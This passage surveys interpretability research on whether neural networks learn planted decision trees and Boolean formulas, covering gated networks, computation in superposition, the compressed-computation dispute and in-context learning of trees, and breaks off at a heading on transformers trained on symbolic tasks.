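The planted trees are oblique and deliberately hard to learn. Every path has the same number of splits, and every leaf receives the same share of the data. The splits lie at right angles to each other, so the result of one gives no information about the result of another. The two leaves below each of the lowest splits have opposite labels.

The rule "if x1 then x2, else x3" is a small tree of this kind. Half of the inputs with x1 = 1 have the answer 1, and so do half of those with x1 = 0, so the root split alone does no better than chance. Either x2 or x3 alone gives the right answer on six of the eight inputs. CART, a standard method that grows an axis-aligned tree by choosing the most informative split at each step, would therefore start with x2 or x3 and miss the smallest tree. In a tree of depth 4, each of the eight lowest splits, used alone, has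 an accuracy of 56.25%, because it determines the label on one eighth of the data and does no better than chance on the rest. Each of the seven splits above them has an accuracy of 50%.

A split that is useless over the whole data set can still be decisive within a part of it. Banerjee and colleagues measure this with a local discontinuity coefficient. For labels Y of +1 or -1, a region R and a split that asks whether f(X) is positive, it is

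γ(R, f) = ½ |E[Y | X in R, f(X) > 0] - E[Y | X in R, f(X) < 0]|,

or half the difference between the average labels on the two sides. Over all inputs, the coefficient for x1 in the example is 0. Among inputs with x2 = 1 and x3 = 0, the answer is always x1, so the coefficient is 1. Their hypothesis is that training moves the places where the network's output jumps toward the places where the labels change, and that the pull is stronger when the region in which a split decides the label is larger.

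### A network whose splits form a list

Testing this requires knowing where the network's output can jump. The flat splits in a ReLU network's first layer are easy to list, but the boundary of a deeper neuron bends wherever an earlier neuron switches on or off. *Half-Space Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Lorik, Ramaswamy and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) gives an example of a network with one input variable, where a path through two neurons is active between 0.5 and 1.5 and again between 2.5 and 3.5, but not in the gap. In another of the paper's examples, an arbitrarily small change in one weight shrinks a path's active region from half of the plane to a quarter.

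The deep linearly gated network avoids these bends by dividing the work between two networks with the same layout. The gating network has no ReLUs. Each of its neurons adds up weighted values from the layer below, so even in the last layer the result is a weighted sum of the original inputs, and the neuron's gate is open when that sum is at least zero. The value network contains only weights. The output is a sum over all paths π that pass through one neuron in each of L layers:

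output(x) = Σ g(π) · G₁(x) · G₂(x) · … · G_L(x).

Each G is 1 if the gate on the path in that layer is open and 0 if it is closed, and g(π) is the product of the value network's weights along the path. A path therefore contributes its fixed value when all its gates are open. Four layers of 20 neurons have 160,000 paths but only 80 gates, and each gate is an oblique split. Listing the 80 sets of weights lists every place where the output can jump. (During training, a sigmoid replaces the hard gate, as in the softened trees of the previous section.)

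The example rule fits into two layers with two gates each, if each gate may also include a constant. In the first layer, one gate is open when x1 = 1 and the other when x1 = 0. In the second, one is open when x2 = 1 and the other when x3 = 1. If the paths "x1 = 1, x2 = 1" and "x1 = 0, x3 = 1" have a value of 1 and the other two have a value of 0, the network computes the DNF. Swapping the two layers doesn't change any of the products, so you can read the tests in the rule from the list of gates, but not that x1 is the root.

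### Where the gates ended up

In the main experiment, Banerjee and colleagues used a planted tree of depth 4, which has 15 splits, to label 30,000 points on the surface of a sphere in 100 dimensions. They trained a gated network with 80 gates on these points and measured the distance between each gate's direction and the direction of each planted split. On this scale, perpendicular directions are about 1.41 apart.

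Before training, the gate nearest to each split was about 1.2 away, an angle of about 74 degrees. After training, the nearest gate was 0.05 to 0.10 away for all 15 splits, or roughly 3 to 6 degrees. Random directions in 100 dimensions practically never come that close, so training must have moved the gates there. Thirteen gates ended within 0.3 of the root split, even though that split alone predicts nothing.

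The root split has 13 gates near it, so the size of a cluster might reveal a split's position in the tree. The table gives the number of gates within 0.3 of each planted split in this network and three others: one with wider layers, one that trains each gate's input weights directly, and one that stores a separate value for every path.

| Gated network | Gates | Near the root | Near its 2 children | Near the 4 splits below | Near the 8 lowest splits |
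|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80 | 13 | 3, 5 | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 1 |
| Standard, wider | 400 | 27 | 4, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0, 2, 1, 0, 1 |
| Direct gates | 40 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Stored path values | 40 | 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 2, 2, 1 | 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 |

In the 80-gate network, the root and perhaps its two children can be identified from the number of gates clustered near each split. Cluster size is not a reliable guide to order below that, because two of the lowest splits have more gates than three of the splits above them. In the version with direct gates, every split has exactly one gate nearby, so cluster size gives no information about order. Cluster sizes also can't show which lower split belongs under which child.

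Widening the network made the coverage worse. With 400 gates, four splits had no gate within 0.3, and the nearest gate to one of them was 0.68 away. Banerjee and colleagues attribute this to the greediness of gradient descent, the usual training method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. They say this greediness moves many parts of the network toward the same split.

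### Extracting a tree by training again

Banerjee and colleagues find the order of the splits differently. They train a gated network on all the data, cluster its gates, and use the center of the largest cluster as the root of a new tree. They then divide the data at that split and train a new gated network on each half. Within each half, the next planted split is the root, so it should again have the largest cluster. They repeat this until the remaining data have a single label or are too few to continue. A complete tree of depth 4 requires training 15 networks.

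The table gives the test accuracy of the extracted trees on three synthetic data sets, each labelled by a known tree of depth 4. The linear classifier divides the data with a single hyperplane.

| | 20 inputs, 20,000 examples | 100 inputs, 30,000 examples | 500 inputs, 50,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated network | 96.1% | 94.3% | 65.1% |
| Extracted tree | 93.1% | 88.2% | 62.5% |
| ReLU network | 90.6% | 82.3% | 62.1% |
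| Linear classifier | 63.4% | 61.9% | 60.7% |
| CART | 57.3% | 54.5% | 51.5% |

On the first two datasets, the extracted trees are far more accurate than CART and somewhat more accurate than ReLU networks, and Banerjee and colleagues report that the extracted splits closely match the planted ones. On the third, the extracted tree is less than two points more accurate than the linear classifier, so its accuracy is poor evidence that it recovered the planted tree.

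The extracted tree is good evidence about the data but weaker evidence about any single network. Its root comes from one trained network, but the order of the remaining splits comes from dividing the data and training again. The reported scores compare the tree's predictions with the true labels, so they don't measure how closely the tree matches the first network.

It might still be possible to recover the order of the splits from a single network by measuring how they interact. Two splits interact if the effect of one on the answer depends on the result of the other. In a planted tree of depth 4, each split interacts only with those above and below it on its own paths. The root therefore interacts with all 14 other splits, each of its children with 7, each split on the next level with 4, and each of the lowest with 3. An experimenter could group the gates near each planted split, flip the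 groups two at a time, and see which pairs interact. This would reconstruct the tree without retraining, provided that the 44 gates in the main experiment that were not near any split have little effect on the answer.

### Which of the four tests the gated network passes

The measurements suggest that the networks pass the reading test. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, a gate 3 to 6 degrees away from a split gives the same result as the split on about 97 to 98% of inputs. An observer who knows the planted tree can therefore read nearly every result of a split from the gate nearest to that split.

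Banerjee and colleagues did not run the swapping or removal tests. Swapping the root's result would require changing all 13 nearby gates together, because changing one would leave the other 12 unchanged. A gate at a distance of 0.3 disagrees with the planted split on almost 10% of inputs, so some predictions would fail for that reason alone. Even a gate very close to a split might have little influence on the output if the paths through it had small values or cancelled each other.

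The gates fail the silence test because they evaluate all the splits in parallel. The value network could still pass, depending on the order of its layers. In the two-layer version of the example rule, the value neuron behind the x2 gate receives a signal only when x1 = 1. If the layers are swapped, that neuron comes first and is active on both branches. Nobody appears to have checked which order training produces.

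Fixing the connections in advance can guarantee the order. *Vanilla Gradient Descent for Oblique Decision Trees* (Panda, Genest and colleagues, 2024) describes a network whose trainable weights correspond one to one to a tree's splits. Each leaf adds up the magnitudes of the split values, leaving out any whose sign contradicts the leaf's path, so the leaf that the tree would select always has the highest total. Gradient descent then learns a real tree, but it does so because the architecture allows nothing else.

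### What carries over to ordinary ReLU networks

Banerjee and colleagues expect their findings to hold for ReLU networks too. The main evidence is that gated and ReLU networks behave alike in other respects. Lorik and colleagues trained both on points around a circle, with a target that varied slowly on one half and quickly on the other. In both networks, many more paths became active on the slowly varying half, and this pattern appeared early in training. They concluded that the gated network is a faithful stand-in for a ReLU network, but only hypothesized that ReLU networks learn features in the same way.

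Other work measures the linear regions of a ReLU network. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) cites an experiment in which their number fell fairly suddenly late in training. A network with fewer regions converts to a smaller tree, but one cannot tell from the number of regions whether the remaining boundaries lie along the splits of the tree that labelled the data.

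The closest evidence on branches in ordinary networks comes from a different task, and it suggests that they don't form a separate module for each branch. *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) trained ReLU networks to list the properties of an item. The input named one of three contexts. Some properties applied in all three contexts, and others in only one. After training, one group of neurons was active in every context, and each of three other groups was active in two of the three. No neuron was specific to one context, whereas a tree-like solution would have a separate group of neurons for each.

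Each of these three groups also produces properties that don't belong to the current context, and the other groups cancel them, much as network B cancels x3. Removing one group should therefore cause errors in two contexts. With four or five contexts, each group was active in all but one, so more contexts shared each group as the number of branches grew. A second hidden layer didn't change the pattern.

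Jarvis and colleagues attribute the sharing to learning speed. They prove that, for their task, this arrangement reduces error faster than any other available to a network with one hidden layer. The trained network's error curve matched the curve for this arrangement, and groups specific to a single context learned more slowly. The proof assumes that each item and each context has its own input bit, so it doesn't cover trees that split on weighted sums.

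Speed can also determine whether a network learns an unnecessarily complicated rule. In a second task, Jarvis and colleagues used four points that a network could separate either with a single cut, at a distance Δ from the nearest points, or by treating them as an XOR problem with a separate pathway for each point. The ReLU networks switched to the XOR solution when Δ fell below about 0.82, although the single cut would still have worked.

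Researchers can repeat the planted-tree experiment on ReLU networks without a new architecture. The splits in the first layer are straight, so their distances to the planted splits can be added to the same table. For a deeper neuron, an experimenter can calculate the weighted sum it computes around each training point and check whether its boundary there runs along a planted split. Leaving out the deeper layers could miss most of the alignment. In the standard gated network, the first-layer gates barely moved and most of the alignment happened in later layers, although Banerjee and colleagues regard this as a side effect of how they built the gates.

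### The order in which training learns nested rules

The final positions of the gates don't show which splits the network learned first. Theory gives a prediction for rules on yes/no inputs. If "yes" is +1 and "no" is -1, the example rule is

½x2 + ½x3 + ½x1x2 - ½x1x3.

The inputs x2 and x3 each have their own term, but the root x1 appears only in products. In *The staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) studied functions in which each product multiplies a smaller term by one more input, such as x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3. They trained a five-layer ReLU network with 30 inputs on a ten-term function of this kind. The network learned the terms from smallest to largest and reached almost zero error. The same network learned nothing useful when the target was only the last term, the product of ten inputs.

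The example rule has the staircase property as well, since each product contains x2 or x3. Gradient descent should therefore learn the lowest splits first and the root afterward, which is the reverse of the order a tree applies them in. The same holds for a balanced tree of depth 4 that tests a different yes/no input at each split.

Trees of the same shape can be far harder to learn. Suppose a tree of depth 4 tests x1 at the root, x2 at both nodes on the second level, x3 throughout the third and x4 throughout the fourth, and its leaves are labelled with the product x1x2x3x4. This tree also has 15 splits, balanced leaves and an uninformative root, but it has no smaller term that the network could learn first. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure the difference with a function's leap, which is the largest number of new inputs the network has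 to discover at once when it learns the terms in the best order. They conjecture that learning a function of leap k on d inputs takes about d^(k-1) training steps, or about d when k = 1. With 100 inputs, the tree with separate inputs has a leap of 1 and would take on the order of 100 steps, while the product has a leap of 4 and would take about a million.

The evidence for this picture is strong but doesn't fully cover planted trees. *The merged-staircase property* (2022) shows that a version of the property is necessary, and nearly sufficient, for two-layer networks to learn a function of a few inputs from a number of examples proportional to d. The conjecture about leaps excludes a small set of exceptional coefficients, and a tree could be one of the exceptions because its coefficients follow a rigid pattern (all four in the example have size ½). In the gated network, the root ended up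 with the most gates, even though the analogous prediction is that it would be learned late. A split could be learned late and still end up with many gates, but Banerjee and colleagues give distances only for the start and end of training, which don't show when the root was learned.

### Trees that arrive in the prompt

Researchers can use in-context learning to test a transformer, the attention-based type of network behind language models, on a planted tree it was not trained on. The prompt contains labelled examples followed by an unlabelled input, and the model predicts the missing label. The weights stay fixed, so they can hold at most a general procedure for inferring trees, and any representation of the current tree has to be in the activations.

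Garg and colleagues (2022) showed that transformers trained from scratch on prompts of examples labelled by decision trees can predict the labels that unseen trees assign. *Spectral Transformer Neural Processes* (2026) lists this result alongside similar ones for linear functions and small networks. MetaTree (2024) instead trained a transformer to write out a decision tree for the data it receives. Anyone can inspect the tree that MetaTree produces, but neither result shows how the transformer computes its output.

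*Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* (2026) describes the main dispute about in-context learning as whether a model retrieves and averages similar examples or constructs a learning algorithm. Planted trees could help distinguish these explanations. With 20 yes/no inputs, of which the example rule uses three, a query may match an example in the prompt on every input except x1. If x2 and x3 differ from each other, the query and the example have opposite labels. A model that copies the label of the nearest example then gets the query wrong, while one that has inferred the tree gets it right. The test would have to cover many kinds of prompt, since work on in-context learning shows that a single transformer can use different procedures for different inputs.

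The mechanism is better understood for simpler data. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, in which each symbol depends only on the one before it. The models differed in whether they memorized the chains or generalized to new ones, and in whether they used only how often each symbol occurred or used pairs of neighboring symbols. They traced these behaviors to distinct circuits and found that the number of chains in training determined where memorizing gave way to generalizing. A similar study of trees would vary the number of training trees and look for the point at which a model stops recognizing familiar trees and starts to infer new ones.

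Tabular foundation models apply in-context learning to whole tables. The best known, TabPFN, learns from synthetic tables and then predicts missing labels in real ones. Tree-based methods are among its main competitors. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) tested it on tables in which one column was a·b + c. Probes could recover the intermediate product a·b, especially from the middle layers. The study tested this on an arithmetic formula, not a decision tree, and left causal experiments to future work.

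*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (June 2026) uses causal analysis to investigate which components of the newer TabPFN-2.5 perform particular computations and in which layers these computations emerge. It describes itself as the first causal analysis of the inner workings of such a model. No published study appears to have looked inside one for the splits of a known decision tree that labelled its data.

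Such a study could run interchange interventions between two prompts with the same inputs, labelled by trees that differ only at the root. If the interventions can transfer only the final prediction, and swapping an intermediate value never changes the branch while leaving the lower splits in place, the model probably doesn't represent the root as a separate test.

### The missing experiment

The planted-tree experiment still has to be run on ordinary networks with all four tests. It could start with ReLU networks of two to five hidden layers and trees of depth 2 to 6. Some trees should be balanced, and others should be long chains in which most branches end early, because a network may have no separate parts for a branch that few inputs take. The trees should also vary in how informative the root is and in whether they reuse input variables across nodes, because the leap can matter more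 than the depth. Each network should get nearly every test input right before the search begins. In Banerjee and colleagues' comparison, the ReLU network with 100 input variables was wrong on almost 18% of inputs, so a search for the full tree inside it could fail because the network had not learned it.

Experimenters should search directions that combine several neurons as well as single neurons, and should group the parts using one set of inputs before testing them on another. They can check the method on networks built with Biau and colleagues' recipe, and use networks trained on shuffled labels as a baseline.

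The tests a network passes and fails would then distinguish a modular tree from the alternatives. A network that shares parts among branches, as in Jarvis and colleagues' task, could pass the reading and swapping tests but would fail the removal and silence tests. A network that only detects the "yes" leaves, like A, would fail the reading test at the root. Repeating the tests at intervals during training would show whether the lowest splits appear before the root, as expected from the staircase results.

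## Networks trained on Boolean formulas

The ANDs in a DNF have no order, unlike the splits of a planted tree, whose order complicates the search for them. A network with one hidden layer can therefore evaluate all the ANDs at once and add up the results. Network A does this with one neuron per AND. In the preprint *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained small ReLU networks on such formulas and found instead that each AND uses several neurons and each neuron serves several ANDs.

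### One AND, several neurons

In feature channel coding, the code of an AND is a set of neurons that each have positive weights from both inputs. Each neuron computes ReLU(xi + xj - b), where b is 1 in exact logic and usually a bit smaller in trained networks. The next layer combines the neurons in the code, so no single neuron has to be reliable.

In the small example below, x1 AND x2 has the code {1, 2} and x3 AND x4 has the code {2, 3}, so the two codes share neuron 2.

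| | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | -1 |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | -1 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | -1 |

To read an AND, we average the neurons in its code.

| Inputs that are on | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Reading of x1 AND x2 | Reading of x3 AND x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| x3, x4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
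| x1, x3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x1, x2, x3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3/2 | 1 |

The interference appears when x1 and x3 are on. Neither AND is true, but neuron 2 counts two active inputs whether or not they belong to the same AND, so both readings are 1/2. A cutoff at 3/4 still gives the right answers in this case, but it fails when x1, x2 and x3 are on, because the reading of x3 AND x4 reaches 1 although x4 is off.

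Shared codes therefore work best when few inputs are on at once. Longer codes also help. If each AND had three neurons and shared only one, the false reading in the last row would be 2/3, which is below the cutoff.

### What training produced

In one experiment, Adler and colleagues trained a network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output to compute an OR of eight ANDs, with each input in exactly one AND. They used 30,000 training examples, each with two to six inputs on. The formula was true for about half of the examples.

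The trained network encoded x3 AND x11 with six neurons and x9 AND x13 with four, and two neurons were in both codes. Neuron 4 was part of the codes for four of the eight ANDs. It responded similarly to x3 with x11, which makes the formula true, and to x3 with x4, which doesn't. The other neurons in the code distinguished the two cases, because x3 and x11 had six neurons in common and x3 and x4 had only two.

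Neurons with a negative weight to the output provide evidence that the formula is false. One of them has positive weights for x3 and x4 and a negative weight for x11. Turning on x3 and x4 activates it and lowers the output, while turning on x11 largely cancels the effect of x3. For each AND, these neurons roughly compute an XOR, activating when only one of the two inputs is on.

The network had enough neurons to use a separate one for each AND, which would have avoided interference. Shared neurons are therefore not evidence that a network has too few neurons. Adler and colleagues suggest that gradient descent did not find the solution with separate neurons because far more solutions have overlapping codes, but they do not prove this.

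### Reading the formula from the weights

An experimenter can read the codes from the signs of the weights without running the network. Among the hidden neurons with a positive weight to the output, the two inputs of each AND have nearly identical columns of weights, and the neurons where both weights are positive form that AND's code.

That procedure uses the known formula to arrange the columns. To recover an unknown formula, Adler and colleagues took the absolute values of the first-layer weights and paired each input with the input whose column correlated most closely with its own. They tried ten random formulas at each combination of network size and training-set size. Once a network had enough data to learn its formula, this method almost always recovered every pair.

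Assuming the inputs come in pairs, the matching shows which ones belong together, but not what the network does with them. The neurons' biases help identify the operation. Among neurons with a positive output weight, the bias averaged -0.61 in networks trained on ANDs and about 0.01 in networks trained on a plain OR.

A correct description of the logic a network learned can still differ in form from the formula that produced the labels. When the formula was an AND of eight ORs, the network learned the formula's negation, an OR of eight ANDs, each of which was true when both of its inputs were off. A negative output weight then reversed the answer.

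The codes also contain information that the labels don't. Adler and colleagues trained a network with 128 inputs and 128 hidden neurons to detect four consecutive ones, with only yes/no labels. A simple decoder that was given only the hidden activations and the codes found the exact positions of all such runs, or correctly reported that there were none, on 82.6% of test inputs. However, the decoder got the yes/no question wrong about 7% of the time, compared with 1 to 2% for the network, so it missed part of the computation.

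### How often codes occur and where they run out

Adler and colleagues tested whether the codes could be accidental, using formulas in which each AND took four of 32 inputs. They counted the neurons with a positive output weight and positive weights for all four inputs of an AND. They compared these counts with those from random weights that had the same balance of signs.

With 4 ANDs and 64 hidden neurons, each AND had about 14 such neurons. Random signs would give about two, since half of the neurons have a positive output weight and one in 16 of those would match by chance. The excess was smaller in crowded networks with 64 ANDs, where the count was about twice chance in the smallest networks and almost 1.7 times with 128 neurons.

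In networks with 16, 32 and 64 hidden neurons, training error began to appear when the number of ANDs reached the number of hidden neurons. Adler and colleagues attribute this to a lack of room. A neuron with positive weights for half of the 32 inputs can hold four separate ANDs. If half of the j hidden neurons have a positive output weight, the network has 2j places for ANDs, an average of 2j/k for each of k ANDs. Errors began when this average fell below about 1.5 to 2.

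This estimate matches the point where errors begin, but it isn't a strict limit because it ignores ANDs that share inputs. For 64 ANDs and 32 neurons, it allows one code neuron per AND, and random signs would also provide one. Adler and colleagues note that overlap matters more for two-input ANDs, and that networks could learn many more of those. They also acknowledge that the four-input networks don't really achieve superposition, since they fail at about one AND per neuron.

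Counting codes doesn't measure how much they contribute to the answer. In a network with 32 neurons and four ANDs, the positive codes had formed by the second pass through the data, but the training error was still around 55% after they settled. The error reached zero only when the neurons with negative output weights changed their patterns. Ablating each group of neurons in the trained network would show how much the decision depends on it.

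The evidence for deeper networks is limited. Adler and colleagues recovered the codes after adding a layer that mixes the inputs, but this layer has no ReLU, so multiplying its weights by those of the next layer undoes the mixing. They also trained networks with 32 hidden neurons and several outputs, each with its own eight ANDs. With two outputs, the network got both right on 97.3% of test inputs, and with three it got all of them right on 95.1%. With four outputs, or 32 ANDs, about a third of its answers were wrong. In the two-output network, each neuron with a positive output weight contributed mainly to one output and helped compute several of its ANDs. Adler and colleagues propose a way to decode later hidden layers one at a time, but its central step remains unsolved.

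### How many ANDs fit into a layer

A layer computes in superposition if it computes more features than it has neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) proposed that networks can compute in superposition as well as store features in it, based on a small network that outputs the absolute values of its inputs.

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) prove that one layer can compute the ANDs of all pairs of m inputs. They connect each neuron to a random subset of the inputs with weights of 1 and a bias of -1, so it responds when at least two of its inputs are on. Averaging the neurons connected to both members of a pair gives their AND. If at most a fixed number of inputs are on at once, unrelated inputs that are on rarely share a neuron.

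The width needed to keep the error at or below ε grows in proportion to (log m)^8/ε², or roughly as √m/ε² if the inputs are themselves in superposition. Using one neuron per pair would require about m²/2 neurons.

These bounds describe how network size grows, but they are poor guides to actual sizes. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that (log m)^8 is about 2.5 × 10^10 for a million inputs. With an error of 0.1 and a constant factor of 1, the construction would need five times as many neurons as a network that gives each pair its own neuron.

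In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024, revised 2026), Adler and Shavit study networks that can be made to compute any list of N pairwise ANDs by setting their weights. Up to constant factors, they prove that such a network needs at least √(N log N) neurons and construct one with √N · log N. The lower bound means that n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n ANDs. Storing features takes far fewer neurons, since the number of features that n neurons can represent grows exponentially with n.

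The lower bound comes from counting the N! possible orders of N ANDs, because the weights must encode which order the network should produce. For 1,000 ANDs, this takes about 8,530 bits. A single square layer with 8-bit weights needs at least 33 neurons to hold that much information, though 33 may not be enough to do the computation. The bound assumes a fixed number of layers and a fixed precision for each weight.

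Hänni and colleagues' all-pairs network computes about m²/2 ANDs with √m neurons, but this doesn't contradict the bound because, as Shi and colleagues explain, the tasks differ. Computing all pairs is one fixed task, so the weights don't have to specify a choice. Learning a formula from data requires choosing among many formulas, which makes it closer to Adler and Shavit's task.

### What trained networks do with too few neurons

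Training may not find these constructions. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks on the all-pairs task. His standard network had 100 inputs, three of them on at a time, and 1,000 hidden neurons to compute 4,950 ANDs. It learned an approximate solution in which every neuron contributes to every AND, so there are no separate codes.

Each neuron's weights take roughly two values, such as 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and -0.25 for the rest, with no apparent pattern to which inputs get which value. For any pair of inputs, the neurons fall into four groups according to the signs of the two weights. The table shows one neuron from each group, with a bias of 0.05 and all other inputs off.

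| x1, x2 | Both weights positive | Only x1's positive | Only x2's positive | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0, 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the outer columns, subtracting the middle two and multiplying by 4 gives AND. In the real network, averaging over many neurons in each group reduces the interference from other inputs. Newgas found that the network learned cruder solutions instead when about ten or more inputs were on. He also found that training spread the computation of the ANDs over all the neurons, even when there were enough to give each AND its own.

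The networks that Adler and colleagues trained failed at about one AND per neuron, whereas Newgas's network computes almost five. The results aren't directly comparable, because Newgas's ANDs have two inputs instead of four and each has its own output and label.

### The compressed-computation dispute

A better-known apparent example of computation in superposition has another explanation. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to output the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, most of which are zero at any time. A network that computes 50 of the outputs exactly and ignores the other inputs has an average squared error of 0.0833 per active input. The trained network had a lower error, apparently because it computed more than 50 functions.

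*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina et al., 2026) traces the advantage to the architecture. A shortcut adds the network's input to its output, and a fixed random encoding slightly mixes the inputs along the way. The paper shows that training this network is equivalent to training a plain one on the labels ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M describes the mixing. The network can therefore reduce its error by fitting the mixing term instead of computing more ReLUs.

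The advantage disappeared when M was set to zero. A network trained with the mixing also returned to the baseline error as soon as training continued on clean labels, which rules out the explanation that mixing helps training find a better solution. The advantage grew with the size of M up to a point, and the neurons' weights lay mostly along 50 directions determined by M.

The case is strong but incomplete. A network that Bhagat and colleagues built from M alone reproduced the general pattern of errors but did not match the trained network's performance. Shi and colleagues add that each experiment was run only once, without error bars.

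*Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) is a follow-up that shares an author with that paper. It made the same kind of network share its neurons by removing the shortcut and training on the fourth power of the error instead of its square. Suppose a network can either make an error of 1 on one input and none on another, or an error of 0.8 on both. Squared error favors ignoring one input, with a total of 1 rather than 1.28, while the fourth power favors handling both inputs, with a total of 0.82 rather than 1.

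When trained with squared error, the network handled half of the 100 inputs and ignored the rest. When trained with the fourth power of the error, it handled all 100 about equally well, and its loss was about 1/26 that of the best solution in which inputs don't share neurons. Each input had a code of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 codes.

They also tested the codes causally by taking the activation values produced by one input and placing them on the neurons in another input's code. In every pair they tested, the second input's output was the largest, so the choice of neurons determines which output responds. The same test would work on the AND codes, although applying ReLU to one number is not a logical rule. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to use the network, whose workings are known, to test methods that split a network's weights into components.

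### XOR and parity

Neither of two random bits alone predicts their XOR, but the neurons in Newgas's table can still compute it. Adding the middle two columns, subtracting twice the last one and dividing by 0.15 gives 0, 1, 1, 0. A reader could therefore recover the XOR of any pair of bits from a network trained only on ANDs.

Hänni and colleagues prove that every pairwise AND can be read linearly from a wide enough layer even if its weights are random, which further weakens the reading test. They suggest that something similar could explain why Marks (2024) was able to read arbitrary XORs of concepts from language models.

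Parity extends XOR to more inputs and equals 1 when an odd number of them are on. For ten inputs, a DNF needs 512 ANDs and a tree needs 1,024 leaves, but a ReLU network needs only ten neurons because it can use the number of active inputs, s. For three inputs, parity is s - 2·ReLU(s - 1) + 2·ReLU(s - 2), which gives 0, 1, 0 and 1 as s goes from 0 to 3. Such a network agrees with the tree on every input but fails the reading test, since knowing that two inputs are on isn't enough to tell whether x1 is one of them.

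In sparse parity, the output depends on only a few of many inputs, and the network has to learn which ones. Under a conjecture by Abbe and colleagues, this takes about 10,000 training steps for a parity of three inputs among 100.

A simple experiment could show how a network computes a sparse parity it has learned. All inputs with the same number of relevant bits on should produce nearly the same hidden activations if the network counts those bits, and different activations if it has a separate code for each combination.

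### What shared codes mean for the four tests

We can extend the small example by connecting x5 and x6 to neurons 1 and 3. The three neurons now compute three ANDs, and each neuron helps compute two of them. If at most two inputs are on, the neurons' outputs add up to 2 when an AND is true and to at most 1 otherwise, so a cutoff at 3/2 computes the OR of the three ANDs exactly.

This network passes the reading test because the average of neurons 1 and 2 exceeds 3/4 only when x1 AND x2 is true. Neuron by neuron, it fails the other three:

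- Swapping: if x3 and x4 are on and we copy the values of neurons 1 and 2 from an input with everything off, the total drops to 1. The output becomes "no" although x3 AND x4 is still true.
- Removal: setting neurons 1 and 2 to zero removes x1 AND x2 but also makes the network miss the other two ANDs.
- Silence: x3 AND x4 activates neuron 2, which belongs to the code of x1 AND x2.

The result changes if we treat the pattern (1, 1, 0) across the three neurons as a single unit. Adding the pattern makes x1 AND x2 true, and subtracting it makes x1 AND x2 false again. When at most two inputs are on, the output always changes as the formula predicts. Subtracting the pattern only when x1 AND x2 is true removes that rule and leaves the others intact. A rule can therefore be exact and causal even if it shares all its neurons with other rules.

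When a network computes more ANDs than it has neurons, the patterns can't all be independent, so removing one will usually disturb others. Barez and colleagues' specificity score would measure that disturbance.

### Nested rules in several layers

A network has little need for several hidden layers to compute a formula with one level of ANDs. In a nested rule, later tests use the results of earlier ones. The network therefore has to read those results from shared neurons, while interference builds up from layer to layer.

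Hänni and colleagues avoid this build-up by alternating layers that compute with layers that correct errors. A network about m^(2/3) neurons wide, up to logarithmic factors, can then reproduce almost any logic circuit of width m, provided there is a fixed limit on how many values are on at once. They cite weak evidence of error correction in GPT-2 small, an early language model, whose outputs barely change when its activations shift slightly. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether trained networks with several layers develop anything like these error-correcting layers.

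Studying this requires a rule that is short when nested and long when flattened. One example splits 32 inputs into two groups of 16. Within each group, eight ORs of two inputs each are joined with AND, and the two results are then joined with OR. The nested rule has 16 of these small ORs, while its flattened DNF has 512 ANDs. Even the negated form, which Adler and colleagues' network tended to learn, has 64 ANDs of four inputs each.

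If their limit carries over, a network with one hidden layer of 32 neurons should fail on this rule. A network with two such layers could succeed by computing the small ORs first and the two larger results second. The experimenter could then look in the second layer for a pattern representing each of the two results and swap it between inputs. If the predicted changes appear only for the final answer, the network probably computes the rule another way.

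## Transformers trained on symbolic tasks

Transformers are well suited to nested rules, because one layer can look up a result that an earlier layer stored at another token. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each input token, and each layer (or block) adds its results to that list. For each token, an attention head scores that token and all earlier ones by comparing the current token's query with their keys. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, giving weights that add up to 1. The head then adds up information from the tokens in proportion to their weights. Scores of 5, 0 and 0 give the first token 98.7% of the weight, so the head in effect looks that token up. Three equal scores give each token a third of the weight, so the head takes an average, which can serve as a count. After the heads, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a ReLU network with one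 hidden layer, processes each token's list separately.

Small transformers, each trained on one symbolic task, learn quite different procedures. Some look things up or count, one tries every possible solution at once, and those trained on modular addition use sine and cosine waves.

### Checking a formula by trying every assignment

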